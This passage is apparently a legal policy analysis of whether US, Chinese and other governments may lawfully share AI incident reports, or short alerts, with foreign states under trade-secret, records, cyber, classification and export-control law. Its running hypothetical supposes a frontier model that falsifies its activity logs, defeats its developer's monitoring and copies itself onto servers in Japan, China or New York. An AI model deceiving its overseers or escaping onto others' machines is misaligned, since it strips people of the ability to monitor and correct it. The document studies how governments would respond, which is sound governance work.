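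According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance asks companies not only to notify the federal government but also to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. An engineer in Japan could use that material, but it would also reveal how the developer's safeguards work. Hoefer adds that a candid report shows what the company knew and when, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent another incident.

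The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Which agency he chooses to receive the reports will matter, because some have a much clearer legal basis than others for dealing with foreign governments.

### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose protected business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". The maximum penalty is a fine and a year in prison, and a convicted official also loses their job. The Act restricts private disclosures, such as a message to a foreign ministry, as well as public ones.

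The Act doesn't cover state officials. It may not cover the President either, since the Justice Department generally reads a statute as not applying to the President if it doesn't mention the office and would limit the office's constitutional powers. On that view, the President could share information with a foreign leader such as Xi Jinping even if it would be a crime under the Act for the official who wrote the President's briefing to do so.

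The Act covers information that officials learn through their work, including from a report that California forwarded, if it concerns a company's "trade secrets, processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", or certain other matters such as its finances. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington treated this list as covering practically all commercial information the government collects. A developer therefore doesn't have to prove that its monitoring system is a trade secret in the strict sense.

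A court is unlikely to apply the Act to a warning that an unnamed developer's model falsifies its activity records, although the Act's literal wording could cover it because the warning has something to do with the developer's operations. The warning describes a danger on other people's machines and reveals nothing about how the developer runs its business. The addresses of the affected servers are also mainly information about the servers' operators. But the Act clearly protects an account of how the developer checks its records and how the model defeated those checks.

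The Act has no express exception for consent, but agencies do release business information when its owner agrees. A developer that has agreed to a disclosure would have little basis for objecting to it. Consent is therefore the simplest way to send a full report, and the government could ask for it when the developer files.

### What counts as "authorized by law"?

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court explained what an agency needs before it can rely on the exception. As a government contractor, Chrysler had to file reports on its employment of women and minorities. When members of the public asked for the reports on one of its plants, officials decided to release them under a Labor Department regulation. Chrysler sued to block the release.

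The Court held that a regulation can authorise disclosure only if it has the force of law. That means it must affect people's rights and obligations, rest on power that Congress granted, and follow the procedures Congress requires, which usually include public comment. The Labor Department's regulation failed this test because the department had issued it without public comment, and Congress had not contemplated disclosure rules of this kind in any of the statutes behind it. A general statute that lets departments manage their own records was not enough. The executive order behind the reporting programme was also insufficient without a grant of power from Congress.

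A memo from the Super Intelligence Force would fail the same test. A regulation might pass. Under *Chrysler*, it is enough that a court can reasonably conclude that Congress contemplated such a regulation, even if the underlying statute doesn't explicitly mention foreign governments or disclosure. The agency could perhaps skip public comment, because federal procedure exempts rules that involve a "foreign affairs function". It would still have to find a suitable statute, and Congress has passed none for AI incidents, although it has legislated specifically on sharing information abroad for the drug and securities regulators.

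*Chrysler* also held that a company cannot sue under the Act directly but can ask a court to set aside a disclosure that the Act forbids. The company has to know about the disclosure in time to do this. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing their confidential information in response to public requests, but it doesn't cover diplomatic messages. A developer might not learn that Japan had its report until after it was sent, when a court could do little about it. Prosecutions under the Act are rare, so the legal advice a cautious official receives may be a more effective restraint than the courts.

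### Would an agreement with another country be enough?

A treaty would authorise disclosure if it provided for sharing incident reports and courts could apply it without further legislation. A treaty that still needed legislation would be less useful, since under *Medellín v. Texas* it would not be enforceable domestic law. A government lawyer could argue that the Trade Secrets Act requires only authorisation, and that the Senate authorises the executive to carry out a treaty when it consents to ratification. That argument is respectable but risky to rely on in a criminal case. For now, the United States has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, which leaves any exchange to each party's judgment.

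If Congress has authorised an executive agreement by statute, that statute can supply the authority to disclose. The law is much less clear when an agreement rests only on the President's own powers. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that such an agreement with the Soviet Union overrode New York State policy. But in *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an agreement with Canada on potato exports, partly because the agreement bypassed a procedure set by Congress. The Supreme Court later upheld the result on other grounds.

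The government could distinguish the potato case by arguing that an executive agreement is itself law. The Trade Secrets Act permits disclosures "authorized by law", so the agreement would not conflict with the Act. The developer would reply that, under *Chrysler*, that authority must ultimately come from Congress. The developer's argument is stronger, because the government's reading would let the executive free its own officials from a criminal statute by signing an agreement with a foreign government.

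The US–China channel is an even weaker basis for sharing reports, because the published commitment is probably not legally binding and doesn't mention sharing them. Agreeing to open a line of communication doesn't authorise officials to disclose a company's secrets.

In an emergency, the government might rely on the President's constitutional powers. In 2000, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that these powers could, in extraordinary circumstances, justify sharing wiretap material with intelligence officials despite statutory limits. That advice concerned recipients inside the US government, but similar reasoning might support telling Japan how to detect a model that was about to disable hospitals in both countries. Such reasoning is a poor basis for routine sharing.

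### Why public-records law doesn't decide the matter

The Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request federal records. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and commercial or financial information obtained from someone else that is "privileged or confidential". *Chrysler* held that the Act's exemptions permit agencies to withhold records but do not forbid disclosure, so exemption 4 alone would not stop a federal official from sending a report to Tokyo.

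In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold information under exemption 4. Lower courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

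An AI developer could easily meet this test for its monitoring methods, especially if the agency had promised in writing to protect them. The ruling may also indirectly affect sharing with foreign governments. Since *CNA Financial*, courts have treated the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, as at least as broad as exemption 4. If *Argus Leader* expanded the exemption, it may also have expanded what the Act covers.

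A foreign government can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but since 2002 the Act has barred intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments or their representatives. Japan's embassy therefore couldn't use the Act to get an incident report from the NSA. It could ask NIST, which would probably refuse under exemption 4. The Act doesn't affect a decision by either agency to warn Japan on its own initiative.

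### The protections for cyber reports

Two cybersecurity statutes offer companies stronger protection, but neither was written with runaway models in mind.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects "cyber threat indicators", technical details that help defenders recognise a threat, such as the addresses of attacking machines. A company that shares indicators with the federal government in the prescribed way keeps its trade-secret protection, and the information is exempt from public-records requests. Officials may use it only for listed purposes, including cybersecurity and responding to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. The listed recipients are federal agencies and their staff. The Act also lets the government share indicators with "non-Federal entities", but it defines that term to exclude foreign governments.

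The 2015 Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Act protects information that companies share after that date only if another extension covers it. Information they shared while the Act was in force remains protected.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in important sectors to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA postponed its target date for issuing the rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The Act's protections resemble those in the 2015 law and extend to voluntary reports. The permitted recipients it lists are also all federal, and CISA must conceal the victim's identity when it shares information from mandatory reports with infrastructure operators or the public.

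The 2022 Act fits AI incidents poorly because it is designed for reports from victims. Hoefer explains that an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. In the hypothetical case, the obvious victims are the operators in Japan and China. The Californian company could argue that falsified monitoring records are an attack on its own systems too, but it might not want to call itself the victim of its own model.

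One useful provision of federal law, section 659 of title 6, lists CISA's functions, which include "engaging with international partners" to collaborate on threat indicators and on information about cybersecurity risks and incidents. The provision has no expiry date. It is the best existing answer to *Chrysler*, because Congress clearly expected CISA to exchange incident information with other countries. However, it doesn't mention confidential business information, and a court might read it as covering only technical indicators. Japan is plainly an international partner, but it is less clear that China is, even after the September agreement.

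The restrictions in the 2015 and 2022 Acts are more specific than this general function, so they would probably prevail if a developer had filed its report under either Act. In that case, CISA should write an alert that doesn't reveal the protected material.

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a precedent for this approach. It tightly protects information that companies voluntarily submit about the security of critical infrastructure, but it lets the government send warnings to "other governmental entities" and the public if officials conceal the source and remove proprietary details. Like the corresponding phrase in New York's RAISE Act, "other governmental entities" leaves unclear whether foreign governments are included. But since the public may receive the warnings, a foreign government such as Japan's presumably may too.

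### When is a report classified?

A company's report starts out unclassified, but the government may be able to classify it after receiving it. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, information can be classified only if it is under the government's control, falls within a listed category such as weaknesses in systems important to national security, and could cause identifiable damage to national security if disclosed. A report that reaches the NSA could meet all three conditions.

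The Atomic Energy Act treats data on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. If an AI model gave someone expert help with a nuclear weapon, the part of the report describing that help might be secret before anyone in government read it. The government can normally share such data only under a special agreement with the recipient country, so a warning sent without one would have to leave it out.

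Under a 1950 statute, federal employees may pass ordinary classified information to representatives of a foreign government only if the President or the head of their agency has specifically authorised it. Executive Order 13526 also lets an agency head authorise emergency disclosure to people without clearance when this is necessary to respond to "an imminent threat to life" or to defend the homeland. These permissions don't settle whether disclosing a company's secrets is lawful under the Trade Secrets Act, although a presidential direction would strengthen the government's argument that it is.

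Classification can delay a warning that would otherwise be easy to send. For example, an agency might add intelligence about the Chinese servers to the developer's unclassified account and mark the whole document secret. Officials should then write the alert from the unclassified part. They could also publish it under the label "TLP:CLEAR", which lets recipients share it without restriction, as the three agencies did with their October guidance. Stricter labels in the same system, the Traffic Light Protocol, limit further sharing and can serve as a form of originator control, but they rely on trusting recipients to comply.

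### Do export controls apply to a warning?

Export controls can apply to information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and stricter rules cover military technology. Giving controlled technical data to a Japanese diplomat in Washington can count as an export to Japan, even if the document never leaves the city.

A two-sentence alert would rarely contain controlled technology, because a list of affected servers doesn't help anyone build or operate a controlled product. A full report might, if it included model weights, code for breaking into computers or a detailed account of how to develop such code. But the regulations exclude "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology for intrusion software. The exclusion covers exchanging necessary information with those responsible for fixing the problem, so it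 could also help a developer that wanted to warn the Japanese operators itself.

The dual-use regulations include a licence exception for exports that federal agencies make as part of a programme with foreign governments. The programme must be "authorized by law", so the exception depends, as the Trade Secrets Act does, on whether a law authorizes the sharing. Another exception covers transfers to agencies of certain cooperating governments, including Japan's but not China's. The military rules exempt some transfers by federal agencies, but they generally prohibit exports of military technology to China.

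The dual-use controls do not cover anything the government publishes. An agency could therefore reach operators in both countries quickly by posting a public alert, as long as the alert contained nothing that attackers could exploit.

### What has the government promised developers?

The June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing of AI models before release. The NSA and a centre within NIST carry out the tests, according to Emergent. The Trade Secrets Act applies to officials who see the test results, whatever assurances the company has received about them. Under *Argus Leader*, a written assurance would also help the agency resist public-records requests. But executive orders normally state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so a company that wanted a firm promise would need one in its own agreement with the agency.

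A stricter rule covers one type of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement, which federal laboratories often use to work with companies. The governing statute forbids disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from the company, with no exception for disclosures "authorized by law". If NIST learned of the hypothetical model's deception while testing the model under such an agreement, it would be less free to tell Japan than if the developer had sent in a report.

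In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These pledges remain voluntary and cover how the companies run themselves, and none of them commits the government to secrecy.

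The auditors may learn more about incidents than any public authority. They work for the company, so their contract with it, not the Trade Secrets Act, determines whom they may tell. Federal officials will have nothing to pass on unless the contract or the company allows an auditor to inform the government.

### The hypothetical case under federal law

Suppose the Californian company has reported its deceptive model to California, and the state has forwarded the report to CISA. The report describes the falsified records and how the company's monitoring works, and it lists the servers in Japan and China. The company has not agreed to any disclosure abroad.

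| Federal rule | Short alert | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Probably no bar if it omits the company's methods | Prohibited unless a law authorises it or the company consents |
| Exemption 4 | No bar | No bar |
| Cyber statutes | Probably no bar if it reveals no protected material | Probably a bar if the report came in under the 2015 or 2022 Act |
| Classification | No bar if written from unclassified facts | Needs approval if any part is classified |
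| Export controls | Rarely relevant | Depends on the technical content; harder for China |

CISA could tell Japan that a frontier model has reached the listed servers and that their operators should not trust the activity logs. It can rely on its statutory function of working with international partners. The message contains little or nothing that belongs to the developer. CISA could send China the same message through the new channel once it exists, or through an embassy before then. The legal basis is slightly weaker if China is not a "partner", but a warning that contains no protected information needs no exception to the Trade Secrets Act.

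The US government should not send the full report abroad unless the company consents. CISA can fairly argue that its statute authorises it to share at least the technical findings with Japan. It would be unwise to rely on that argument to share the company's monitoring design when a summary would be enough for the operators to find the model. The September statements don't authorise a transfer to China, and even if they did, security officials would have good reason to object.

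The hardest case is when the operators can detect the model only by a pattern that the developer regards as secret. CISA should ask the developer for consent first, and a company whose model has escaped onto foreign servers would find it awkward to refuse. If it did refuse, CISA could rely on its statutory function and send only the pattern. A court might later disagree, but the official could point to a specific statute and to a record showing that the agency disclosed no more than the operators needed.

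## What do China and other countries allow their authorities and companies to send abroad?

A Chinese company needs official approval before giving incident data to foreign police, and probably before giving it to a foreign regulator. The Chinese government has much more freedom, because the law lets officials decide what to tell other states. Authorities in South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore have few reports to share, because by the end of July 2026 none of the five countries legally required developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

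### What a Chinese company may send

China's main restriction is Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. As translated in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), it states that organisations and individuals in China "must not provide data stored within the mainland territory of the PRC" to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. The law defines data as any record of information, which includes both an incident report and the server logs it is based on. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), the rule also applies to multinationals with operations in China. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan (about $735,000) and the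 company may also lose its business licence.

Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from answering foreign authorities directly. The article's prohibition is in a sentence that doesn't mention foreign requests, so a cautious company would assume that it also covers unsolicited warnings. However, a company could argue that the whole article covers only data a foreign authority has asked for, because its first sentence deals with foreign requests.

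It is less clear which foreign bodies the article covers. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) translates the term as "judicial or law enforcement body", while Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) uses "judicial or enforcement authorities", which sounds broader. The Chinese word, *zhifa*, covers both regulators' enforcement of administrative rules and police work, so the broader translation is probably more accurate. The article plainly covers the FBI and probably covers an office that supervises AI developers. CISA is a doubtful case because it mostly helps victims of attacks.

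Article 36 does not cover two kinds of transfer. A company may write to the private operator of an affected server, because the operator is not a public authority. It may also hand over data that it keeps only outside the mainland, for example at a subsidiary in California. Hong Kong counts as outside the mainland for this purpose.

Other rules apply whoever the recipient is. The Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep "important data" in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law provides for similar rules for other companies. Officials define important data in catalogues, based on how much damage a leak could do to national security or the public interest. A list of compromised American servers is unlikely to qualify, but a detailed account of a weakness in a Chinese power company's systems might.

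China has separate rules for software flaws, which matter here because a model that breaks into other computers may well use a flaw nobody has reported. Under regulations from 2021, the provider of a network product must report a flaw to the industry ministry's platform within two days of discovering it, as Clifford Chance notes. The same regulations bar people who find or collect flaws from giving unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's provider. If a Chinese model got into American servers through an unknown flaw in American software, its developer could give details of the flaw to the software company but not to the US government.

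Under Article 28 of China's Cybersecurity Law, anyone who publishes the warning instead must also follow national regulations if it contains information about cyberattacks or intrusions.

### State secrets and the draft export controls

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, applies to both companies and officials. It defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, that officials have classified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a set time. It lists science and technology among the subjects state secrets can cover. A private developer's incident report isn't automatically a state secret, but an agency could classify it, and a report about a model built for the military might contain state secrets from the start.

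A company can break Chinese law by sending unclassified information abroad. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who illegally gives foreign bodies "state secrets or intelligence", usually with five to ten years in prison. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security and interests, even if nobody has classified them. An account of how an advanced model defeated its monitoring could arguably count as intelligence.

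In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict deploying listed models overseas, but it would not restrict using them through a website or app. It also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

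A short warning transfers no technology, so these controls should rarely affect it. A full report that included code or training methods might need a licence, as it might under US export controls. If a restricted model copies itself onto an American server, a prosecutor could call that an overseas deployment without a licence. The better view is that deploying a model means deciding to put it somewhere, but a developer worried about prosecution might still choose not to report the incident.

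### What the Chinese government may choose to send

The restrictions in Article 36 don't bind the government, which approves transfers. The article directs the authorities to handle foreign requests under the relevant laws and treaties, or "the principle of equality and reciprocity". It sets no deadline or criteria for approving a transfer, and it doesn't regulate warnings the government sends on its own initiative.

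China's government receives incident reports mainly under its cybersecurity laws. Measures in force since 1 November 2025 require all network operators in China, including foreign companies, to report incidents graded "relatively large" or above, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). One example is an incident that affects the personal information of more than a million citizens. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the measures organise the duties in earlier laws and create no new substantive ones. The measures were written for damage to networks and data, so they may not require a report when a model deceives its developer without causing such damage in China.

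Officials who receive these reports have a duty of secrecy. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law requires them to protect personal information, private information and trade secrets that they learn on duty. They "shall not disclose, sell, or illegally provide such information to others" (translation from CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). Article 38 of the Data Security Law imposes a similar duty on state bodies and also covers "confidential commercial information".

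Both duties are narrower than Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which covers whatever the authorities obtain in their work. For example, a Chinese official who tells Washington that an unnamed model falsifies its activity logs reveals no trade secret. The word "illegally" also implies that officials may sometimes lawfully provide even protected information, though neither article explains when. A developer could reply that the ban on disclosing doesn't include that word. But the Chinese verb for "disclose" here is closer to "leak", which doesn't fit a message the leadership has approved.

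Article 32 lets officials use the information "solely for the needs of safeguarding cybersecurity", so they could not lawfully trade a company's report for a concession on tariffs. Warning another country about a runaway model looks like a proper use, especially because Article 8 commits the state to international cooperation on cyberspace. The strongest objection is that Article 2 limits the law to networks in China, so it may safeguard only China's cybersecurity. Even then, officials could argue that warning the United States protects China, because a runaway model on American servers may return to Chinese networks.

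| Chinese rule | Whom it binds | Short warning | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Companies and individuals | Needs approval if it goes to a foreign judicial or enforcement body | The same |
| 2021 rules on software flaws | People who find or collect flaws | Must leave out unpublished flaws, unless it goes to the product's provider | The same |
| State-secrets law | Everyone | No bar if it contains nothing secret | Needs official permission if any part is secret |
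| Draft AI export controls | Exporters | Rarely relevant | May need a licence if it contains listed technology |
| Officials' duties of secrecy | Officials and state bodies | No bar if it reveals no protected information | Depends on what "illegally provide" means |

### How many countries require reports?

Most governments outside the United States and China have no frontier developer to regulate, and few require anyone to report AI incidents. The most detailed evidence is in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers jurisdictions including the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and the UK. Five researchers searched official sources in June and July 2026 for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, and found 101 that met their criteria. Language models helped extract most of the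 provisions, and a researcher checked each provision against the original text.

The database has 105 entries on serious incident reporting across twenty jurisdictions. Of these, 27 are provisions that require or recommend some kind of report, and the other 78 record that a search found no such provision. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany.

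Even the count of 27 provisions overstates how much reporting is compulsory. Nineteen of them set no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those three are in the EU AI Act and the third is a Brazilian rule for AI in the courts. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for the provider of a general-purpose model to report a serious incident.

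The survey left out national security law, where a government might put rules on warning its allies. It also recorded who must report, to whom and by when, but not what secrecy rule protects the report or whether the authority may send it abroad. The answers to those questions have to come from each country's general law.

### Five countries compared

South Korea comes closest to the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes binding duties on developers of the largest models, but neither the Act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Under voluntary guidelines, banks and other financial companies should report at once if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred "or may occur". A draft rule for operators of high-performance AI was out for consultation in the summer and may fill part of the gap.

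Japan relies on guidance. Its two reporting provisions concern the government's own use of AI and apply to public bodies and their suppliers. But a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". If a developer did report, the National Public Service Act would forbid officials to divulge secrets they had learned on duty. Japan has clearer rules for sharing its most sensitive information. The 2013 law on specially designated secrets lets ministries give such secrets to foreign governments that protect them properly, but a company's ordinary incident report wouldn't normally fall under that law.

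In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit, and it has no statutory power to demand reports. Its freedom to share information therefore depends mostly on its agreement with the company and the general law of confidence. English courts allow confidential information to be disclosed if the public interest justifies it, which would probably protect an urgent warning. The Official Secrets Act 1989 could also apply if the information concerned security or intelligence, or if another state had provided it in confidence.

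India handles AI incidents through its cybersecurity system. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that Indian law focuses on cyberattacks and data breaches and has no specific duty to report AI incidents, so a telecoms operator may not have to report that its network degraded because an AI model drifted. But if a model broke into a server, the server's operator would have to report it within six hours to CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team. CERT-In works with its foreign counterparts, but its rules generally require written consent before it identifies an organisation that reported or suffered an incident. India is also well placed to receive warnings from foreign governments, because its Right to Information Act exempts information they supply in confidence from disclosure.

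Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a threshold but doesn't set one. The country has useful precedents in related fields. Its Cybersecurity Act imposes a duty of secrecy on officials, and its data-protection law lets the privacy regulator share information with a foreign counterpart that has promised in writing to follow the regulator's conditions. Singapore could copy the data-sharing clause if the voluntary pilot it proposed in October ever became law.

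| Country | Must a model developer report serious AI incidents? | Main secrecy rule | Is sharing with foreign governments addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No; voluntary guidelines for finance | Criminal law on officials who leak secrets | Not specifically for AI incident reports |
| Japan | No; rules for public bodies and suppliers | National Public Service Act | Yes for designated state secrets, not for ordinary reports |
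| United Kingdom | No | Agreement with the company; law of confidence | Not specifically for AI incident reports |
| India | No; cyber incidents only | CERT-In's rules on identifying organisations | Through cooperation between cyber emergency teams |
| Singapore | No; recommended only | Cybersecurity Act, for reports made under it | Yes in data protection, not for AI incident reports |

These countries would need a legal duty to report AI incidents before a clause on sharing the reports could do much good. Not having one yet is also an advantage, because a legislature can write the duty and the sharing clause together.

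### What the governance index measured

A second comparison does include the United States and China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, and grouped the questions into 22 indicators. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, and described the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

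About a quarter of the countries reached those tiers for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) did so for exchanging risk information across borders and holding joint exercises.

These figures don't show what share of countries have formal arrangements for sharing incident reports. One of the 130 questions is about formal arrangements for sharing incident information, but the report publishes results only for whole indicators. That question also covers sharing between a country's own institutions and notices to its public. A country can reach the second-highest tier for incident reporting without any sharing arrangement if it has a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling actual incidents.

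The cross-border figure has a similar weakness. To reach the top two tiers, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise and either issued a joint safety notice or signed an agreement to share information. A country that had signed such an agreement but never joined an exercise would not be counted. The index therefore supports the general conclusion that exchange across borders is rare, but it doesn't measure how many governments have promised to exchange incident reports.

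### Can sharing be reciprocal?

The United States and China can exchange warnings without matching laws if both governments want to. American law permits officials to send a short alert but doesn't require them to, and Chinese law leaves the same choice to the executive.

US and EU law set published limits on what officials may send. Foreign diplomats can see from the US Trade Secrets Act, for example, why the US government would withhold a developer's full report. But they can't tell from China's Data Security Law what the Chinese government would send or how long approval would take, so they would find a lack of response hard to interpret.

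Discretion can also lead a government to share more. If China's leaders decided to hand over a full incident report, US officials probably couldn't lawfully do the same without the developer's consent or some other legal authority, and the EU would first need a confidentiality arrangement. China's leaders might then feel cheated, although nobody had acted in bad faith. Smaller countries could face the same problem. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could share its own incident records with the EU's AI Office, which has the power to act against a developer, but the AI Office could not send full reports back without a confidentiality arrangement.

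A promise to exchange full reports on equal terms would therefore be hard to keep. The two sides could realistically promise to exchange short alerts instead, with the same few facts each time, because both can already send these lawfully.

It would still be a mistake for a state to make each warning conditional on having received one in return, because withholding a warning as punishment mainly hurts the people running the affected servers. The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 takes a more sensible approach to information about businesses. British authorities deciding whether to disclose it to an overseas authority must consider, as one of several factors, whether the two countries have mutual assistance arrangements.

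### The hypothetical case in reverse

Suppose a Chinese company finds that its unreleased model has been falsifying the records used to monitor it and has reached servers in New York. Nobody has been hurt, and the company keeps its logs in Beijing.

The company may not have to tell its own government, because the incident has done little visible damage to networks in China and may fall below the reporting threshold. Once the RAISE Act applies, however, the company may have to tell New York. The Act covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state, which includes a model running on servers there even if it broke into them. If the company counts as a frontier developer and the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to report. It could object that the legislature meant the Act for companies that choose to do business in the state.

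New York's AI office supervises developers, so it is probably an enforcement body under Article 36. The company would need Beijing's approval to file its report, and Beijing does not have to answer within 72 hours. If approval did not come in time, the company would have to choose between breaking New York's law and risking a fine in China. The same problem would arise if it wanted to call the FBI.

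The Chinese company's safest quick step is to write to the companies that run the servers, identifying the affected machines and warning them not to trust the activity logs. Article 36 doesn't cover private recipients, and a message this short should contain no listed technology or state secret. If the model got in through an unpublished software flaw, the Chinese company should describe that flaw only to the software's provider. The server operators could report the break-in to US authorities, since Chinese law doesn't restrict what an American company tells its own government. But the Chinese company shouldn't ask them to pass the message on, because that would look like a way around Article 36.

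The Chinese government could send Washington the same facts through the planned US–China channel or an embassy. It would have to protect the developer's trade secrets, but it wouldn't need the developer's consent to say that a model had reached servers in New York. But it has to know about the incident first. Beijing will find out if the company asks for approval to contact New York or the FBI. If the company writes only to the server operators, the US government may find out before the Chinese government does.

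## When does trade-secret protection block a warning to another state?

Trade-secret protection blocks a warning only if the warning would be useless without the secret, no law lets officials share the secret, and the developer refuses to consent. This should be rare for a short alert but is much more likely for a full incident report, which may explain how the developer's safeguards work and why they failed.

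The case for a broader obstacle has three premises:

1. Incident reports contain trade secrets.
2. Giving a trade secret to a foreign government is an unlawful disclosure, or it destroys the secret.
3. A warning is of no use without the trade secrets in the report.

Each of the three premises is true of only some information. If all three were true of all information, a government could never lawfully send another state a useful warning.

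### What counts as a trade secret?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three requirements in Article 2:

- The information is secret, meaning that it is not "generally known among or readily accessible to" people who normally deal with that kind of information.
- It "has commercial value because it is secret".
- The person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

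The US federal definition, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), is very close. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to protect the information, which must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out. Until 2016, the test was whether "the public" knew the information. Under the current wording, a fact that every AI company knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

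A developer might claim that the incident itself is a trade secret because customers would leave if they heard about it. The Directive's preamble gives this claim some support, since it treats information as commercially valuable if disclosure would harm a company's "business or financial interests". But Article 2 requires the value to come from secrecy, and a preamble can't remove that requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar idea in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. It reasoned that if sales fall because a disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects, the company has lost its customers' confidence rather than an advantage over its competitors.

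The Directive also protects information "as a body", so a collection of facts can be secret even when each fact is public. A full report could therefore be a trade secret even if a few sentences taken from it are not.

### Which parts of a report are secret?

The table sorts what a report might contain about the hypothetical Californian model that reached servers in Japan and China. "Foreign responder" means the authority or server operator trying to contain the model.

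| Item | Could it be a trade secret? | Does a foreign responder need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Hardly ever | Yes, to know which logs and backups to distrust |
| Type of harm | Hardly ever | Yes, to judge how urgent the problem is |
| Affected systems | Unlikely, since the addresses give the developer no competitive edge | Yes, more than anything else |
| Model identity | Possibly, if the model's existence is secret | Rarely; a description of its behaviour is usually enough |
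| Cause | Often, if it reveals how the developer builds or runs its models | Usually not for containment, but yes for preventing a repeat |
| Safeguards that failed | Often | Only what affects detection, unless the responder uses the same safeguards |
| Training details | Usually | No |
| Weights | Yes, if the developer has kept them private | No |

None of the reporting forms requires the weights or a general account of the training. California's four items need not reveal much about the cause either. The EU list for general-purpose models is more intrusive. According to act legal, it includes the chain of events, evidence of the model's involvement, and a root cause analysis covering the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. These answers are the most likely to contain trade secrets.

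Even an EU report will contain facts that other people already know, and a developer can hardly claim secrecy for facts it took from published sources. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must monitor media reports and research papers for incidents and let users report problems to them.

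Unreleased weights are the clearest trade secret in the table, and a warning might help protect them. If the model copied itself to a Japanese server, a stranger now has its weights. Under the US definition of misappropriation, a person who learned a secret by accident may not use or disclose it once they have reason to know what it is and how they got it. An operator who doesn't know what the files are can't be expected to keep them private. Japanese law might treat the operator differently, but the developer gains nothing by not telling the operator.

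### Is it unlawful to give a trade secret to a foreign government?

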